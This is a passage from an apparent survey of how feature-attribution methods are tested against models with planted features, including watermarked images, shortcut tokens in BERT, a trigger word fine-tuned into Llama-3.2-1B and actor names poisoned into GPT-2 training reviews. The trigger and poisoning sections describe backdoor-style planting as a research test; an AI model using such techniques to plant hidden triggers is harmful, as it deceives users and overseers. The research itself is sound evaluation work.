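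| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of available credit | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice that lists two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries, although correcting either of the other factors would help the applicant more. If the lender's record of credit use were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting them one at a time fails when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither gets any credit. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender who uses the Shapley ranking must justify how it treats interactions, but they don't offer a replacement. Their account is more useful for exposing such choices than for making them. It also lets a lender compare several rankings and then justify the most convenient one, unless someone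 else chooses the ranking method in advance.

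## Tests on models whose relevant features are known

Researchers can build a model whose relevant features they know and check its explanations against those features, which nobody can do for a credit notice. They plant a feature in the training data, arrange the labels so that a model can do well only by using it, and confirm that the trained model does use it. Then they check whether explanations highlight it.

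### Making a feature indispensable

A model doesn't necessarily use a feature that predicts the label. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) identifies this problem in an earlier test that used photographs of dogs and birds. The background always matched the label, and the test treated the background as the correct explanation, but a model could get high accuracy from the animals alone. The paper makes a similar objection to *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), an early benchmark of this kind.

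Their solution is to make the original features less useful. With two classes, they keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, so a model that uses only the original features can expect an accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. At $r = 0.5$ the labels are random. They then alter the images to match the new labels, for example by adding a watermark to every positive image. If a model trained with $r = 0.5$ gets 95% of 200 test images right, it must be using the watermark, since the probability of doing so by guessing is about $10^{-44}$.

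They score an attribution by the share of it that falls in the altered region $F$:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D} |s_i|},$$

where $s_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$ and $D$ is the number of pixels. If the model relies only on the altered region, the share should be close to 100%.

The region must include every place where an alteration could have appeared. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom. A model can tell them apart by looking only at the top, so an explanation of a negative prediction may correctly highlight an empty top edge.

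Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks, each on two similar bird species and one of five alterations: a watermark, blur, noise, or a change in brightness or hue. About 70 of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. On these, SHAP did best of five attribution methods, but it put only 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image on average. A random map would have put about 40% there. The measure penalizes noisy maps heavily, because thousands of faint values outside the regions add up even if a viewer would hardly notice them.

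The methods often detected a watermark better when it was present than when the prediction depended on its absence. SHAP also highlighted watermarks more strongly when they were more visible. This is unfortunate because developers need the most help with cues they can't easily see.

When $r$ is above 0.5, the birds also help predict the label, so it is less clear how much attribution the altered region should get. Zhou and colleagues use the Shapley value to derive a minimum share of $1.5 - r$ for a perfect model, which is 70% at $r = 0.8$. SHAP followed the expected trend for watermarks but not for the other alterations. This mismatch counts less against SHAP than it might seem to, because the minimum comes from dividing up a model's accuracy over a dataset, while SHAP divides up single predictions.

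In one test on text, researchers gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A recurrent network with an attention layer classified over 97% of the reviews correctly, which it could do only by using the articles. Yet the articles received 8.6% of the attention, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words. The network mixes information from neighboring words before it applies attention, so it may have picked up the articles through the words next to them. Someone who reads the attention weights as highlights would still miss the articles.

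### Lexical shortcuts in BERT

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, kept most of the original task intact. They added synthetic examples to three datasets, two of film reviews and one of toxic comments, which made each dataset 20% larger. In the synthetic examples, special tokens determine the label. They used three kinds of shortcut:

- A single token gives the label.
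- A token gives the label only if another particular token is also present.
- Two tokens give the label by their order.

For the two-token shortcuts, some ordinary examples also have one of the tokens added but keep their original labels, so a model can't succeed by reacting to one token alone.

Two checks confirmed that the models had learned the shortcuts. BERT and a recurrent network got at least 99.7% of the synthetic test examples right, and the same architectures trained on the original data got 50%. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points on average.

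The score is precision, the share of the top $k$ tokens that were planted, where $k$ is the number of planted tokens. The table gives the range of scores across the datasets and shortcuts. Integrated gradients uses a placeholder token as its baseline.

| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | Recurrent, one token | Recurrent, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
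| Gradient × input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 |
| LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

No method was reliable on both networks. Gradient × input found all the single-token shortcuts in the recurrent network but did poorly on BERT. A precision near 0.50 on two-token shortcuts can mean that a method usually finds one token and misses the other, which could mislead a developer about the rule.

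Small changes in settings mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging the components of BERT's gradient, instead of taking the gradient's length, lowers precision to between 0.34 and 0.46. LIME mostly did better when it replaced words with BERT's token for unknown words than with the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this is another case of the out-of-distribution problem, because the mask token doesn't occur when BERT is trained on the task. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

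### What the explainer doesn't know

Beam search can't optimize precision on planted tokens the way it optimizes comprehensiveness, because it has no access to the list of planted tokens. Zhou and Shah call such a list privileged information. Scores other than erasure scores can also lack this protection. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) points out that the explainer GreedyAS optimizes a robustness score, so it can be expected to rank first on that score. In a planted test the evaluator also trains the model, so a participant can't add a wrapper like the one Hsia and colleagues built.

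Developers can still game these tests by designing an explainer for a particular benchmark. The special tokens in Bastings and colleagues' datasets don't occur in the original texts, so a program that highlights the rarest token in each text could find most single-token shortcuts without running the classifier. A good benchmark should therefore keep its shortcuts secret or use ordinary words as shortcuts, and include programs like this one as controls.

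### Planted words and erasure scores

Zhou and Shah, who also worked on the bird and beer tests, planted ordinary words and sentences to test whether beam search finds what a model uses. They randomized the labels of film reviews and then changed the texts in one of three ways:

- They inserted a word such as "terrible" or "excellent" at the beginning or end.
- They inserted a short sentence, such as "Not worth the money!" or "I like this movie."
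- They replaced common words throughout the text, for example every article with "a" in negative reviews and "the" in positive ones. This affected 27% of the words on average.

In the symmetric version, they changed the reviews of both classes. In the asymmetric version, they changed only the positive ones.

They measured precision and normalized rank. Normalized rank is the rank of the lowest-ranked planted word divided by the length of the text, so lower is better. If an explanation ranks the only planted word third in a five-word text, precision is 0 and normalized rank is 0.6. If it ranks that word first, precision is 1 and normalized rank is 0.2.

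| Method | Word, symmetric: precision | Sentence, symmetric: precision | Sentence, asymmetric: precision | Replacement, symmetric: precision | Replacement, symmetric: normalized rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| SHAP | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
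| Occlusion | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Beam search | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Random | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

LIME, occlusion and beam search always ranked a single inserted word first, which gave a normalized rank of 0.06. On replacements, a perfect ranking would give a normalized rank of about 0.27, and no method came close.

Beam search had its clearest advantage on sentences inserted only into positive reviews. Removing the sentence leaves an unaltered review, a kind of input the model saw in training and learned to classify as negative, so its confidence in "positive" should drop sharply.

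In the symmetric versions, erasure doesn't turn a text of one class into one of the other. Removing "the" doesn't put "a" in its place, and a review with no inserted sentence is unlike anything in the training data. Zhou and Shah attribute beam search's failures to this mismatch. Redundancy may add to the problem in the replacement test, because removing one altered word leaves many others that indicate the same label. This would explain why occlusion, which removes one word at a time, did worst.

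A high erasure score is some evidence that an explanation will find a planted feature, but the strength of that evidence depends on the feature. Across the six real methods, the rank correlation between precision and Zhou and Shah's combined erasure score on ordinary reviews is 0.6 for symmetric replacements but −0.1 for symmetric sentences. These correlations are rough, since they cover only six methods and the erasure scores come from a different classifier. Gradient saliency had the worst combined score, so a developer choosing by that score would have rejected it, even though it found almost every shortcut that Bastings and colleagues planted in BERT.

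The replacement test may also penalize some faithful explanations, because high accuracy proves only that a model uses some of the planted features, not all of them. A model that used only punctuation could get nearly all the labels right, since most sentences end with a punctuation mark and the mark reveals the class. A faithful explanation would then highlight the punctuation and ignore the articles, but the test would count the articles as missed. The same problem arises with the inserted sentences if a model can recognize each one from a single word.

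### Networks with built-in rules

Researchers can remove this doubt by writing the network's parameters by hand instead of training it. *XAI-Units*, by Lee and colleagues at Imperial College London, includes seven kinds of synthetic table with matching handmade networks. Such tests can catch programming errors. DeepLIFT, a method that compares a network's activations with those for a baseline input, should have given a score of zero to columns that had no effect on the prediction. The version in the Captum toolkit had an average error of 62.9, which fell to zero once the researchers corrected a normalization step.

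But a known network doesn't always determine one correct attribution. In one of the handmade networks, one column can cancel another's effect. For example, the first column would add 3 to the output, but the second cancels it, so the output is 0. XAI-Units treats +3 and −3 as the correct attributions, while the exact Shapley values are +1.5 and −1.5. Both pairs describe the network correctly, but the benchmark scores the Shapley values as wrong. It reports an error of 0.055 for sampled Shapley values and 0.175 for integrated gradients, which can give zero to both columns. Much of the Shapley error may come from this difference in definition. Planted tests avoid the problem when they score only whether a method highlights the right features, and not by how much.

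*AttributionLab* (2023) also uses fully synthetic tests. It concedes that they may look primitive next to real data, but recommends them as a laboratory check before deployment.

### Tests on language models

XAI-Units also trains Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model with about a billion parameters, to answer with a single Chinese character whenever the prompt contains the rare trigger word "bumfuzzle", and to answer normally otherwise. One version uses ordinary fine-tuning, and another uses more aggressive training on the trigger. The score is roughly the share of the attribution that falls on the trigger.

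| Method | Ordinary fine-tuning | Aggressive fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one token at a time | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

The methods rank in the same order for both versions, but the clear results come from a model damaged by aggressive training, which cut its accuracy on school mathematics problems from about 50% to 8.0%. The ordinary version kept its abilities and reportedly also responded to the trigger every time, yet all five methods assigned the trigger almost no importance. The results don't show whether all five methods failed or the response also depended on the rest of the prompt in a way the test didn't account for.

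Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a subtler cue in GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by adding one actor's name to some positive film reviews in the training data and another's to some negative ones. Adding names to only 0.3% of the training reviews lowered accuracy by 33 points on negative reviews that named the "good" actor and positive reviews that named the "bad" one. The model's predictions still depended on the rest of the review as well as the name.

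Because of this, the full set of relevant words isn't known for any single review. Eshuijs and colleagues instead compared two copies of each review, one with the planted name and one with a random name, and tested whether the attribution on the name could distinguish the two copies. LIME and their own method both did this better than integrated gradients. Their method traces the output of individual attention heads back to the input words and needs one run of the model, while LIME needs 3,000. But it had an advantage, because they designed it after studying how GPT-2 processes these same names. They also say it might mislead when a model uses the whole sentence rather than relying on a name, since information about the whole sentence can collect at the final full stop.

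Both models are small by current standards. Work on larger ones sometimes judges attributions against a different kind of reference. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) scores them against the tokens that both GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked as support for an output. Their labels agreed closely, but this doesn't show that the model being explained used those tokens. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) does plant knowledge by training language models on invented facts, but it tests whether methods can find the training documents behind an answer, not the prompt words behind it.

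### Which behavior can be planted

Planted tests cover only rules that researchers know how to induce. A special token or a watermark is easy to add, but it is much harder to make a model depend only on sarcasm or on a contrast between two paragraphs. Bastings and colleagues chose shortcuts made of words partly because highlights are a natural way to show them. They doubt that a person could spot even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted texts.

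A method that succeeds on a simple rule may also fail on a slightly harder one. For the recurrent network, the precision of gradient × input fell from 1.00 on single tokens to 0.35 on one of the two-token shortcuts. Natural predictions often combine many weak cues, so going from a planted shortcut to ordinary behavior may be a larger step than going from one token to two. Failure is more informative than success, because if a method misses the only feature a model could have used, there is little reason to trust it on the same kind of model elsewhere.

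Zhou and colleagues recommend that before developers explain a model that matters, they train a similar model to use a known feature and check that their chosen explanation method finds it. This is practical because the same model can test any number of methods, whereas ROAR requires training new models for each one.

### Finding a cue that nobody has pointed out

In all these tests, the evaluator already knows which features to check. A hospital that worries its model relies on watermarks can add them to scans or remove them and see whether the predictions change, but it needs explanations to find the cues it hasn't thought of.

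*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested explanations on models that verifiably relied on planted artifacts. The explanations were ineffective for detecting an artifact the user didn't already know about, especially one that was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attributions could also wrongly suggest that a model relied on an artifact when it didn't. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues.

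Zhou and Shah propose judging explanations by "demonstrable utility". People with an explanation should do measurably better at a practical task, such as finding a spurious cue or auditing a model for fairness, than people with none or with an older one. An explainer can't optimize this result just by querying the model, because it depends on what people do with the explanation. Sarpong and Commey call evaluations with experts on real tasks rare but often the most relevant to decisions.

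The studies of human-AI teams showed that usefulness is not the same as faithfulness, so a task result can't replace a test with a planted cue. Task studies also need many participants. A fair study needs models with and without the cue, to count false alarms as well as discoveries. It also needs a group that sees no explanation, since people may find the cue from the model's mistakes alone. Comparing five methods and a no-explanation control on two models takes twelve groups, or 360 people at 30 per group. Participants can't repeat the test with the same cue, because they already know it.
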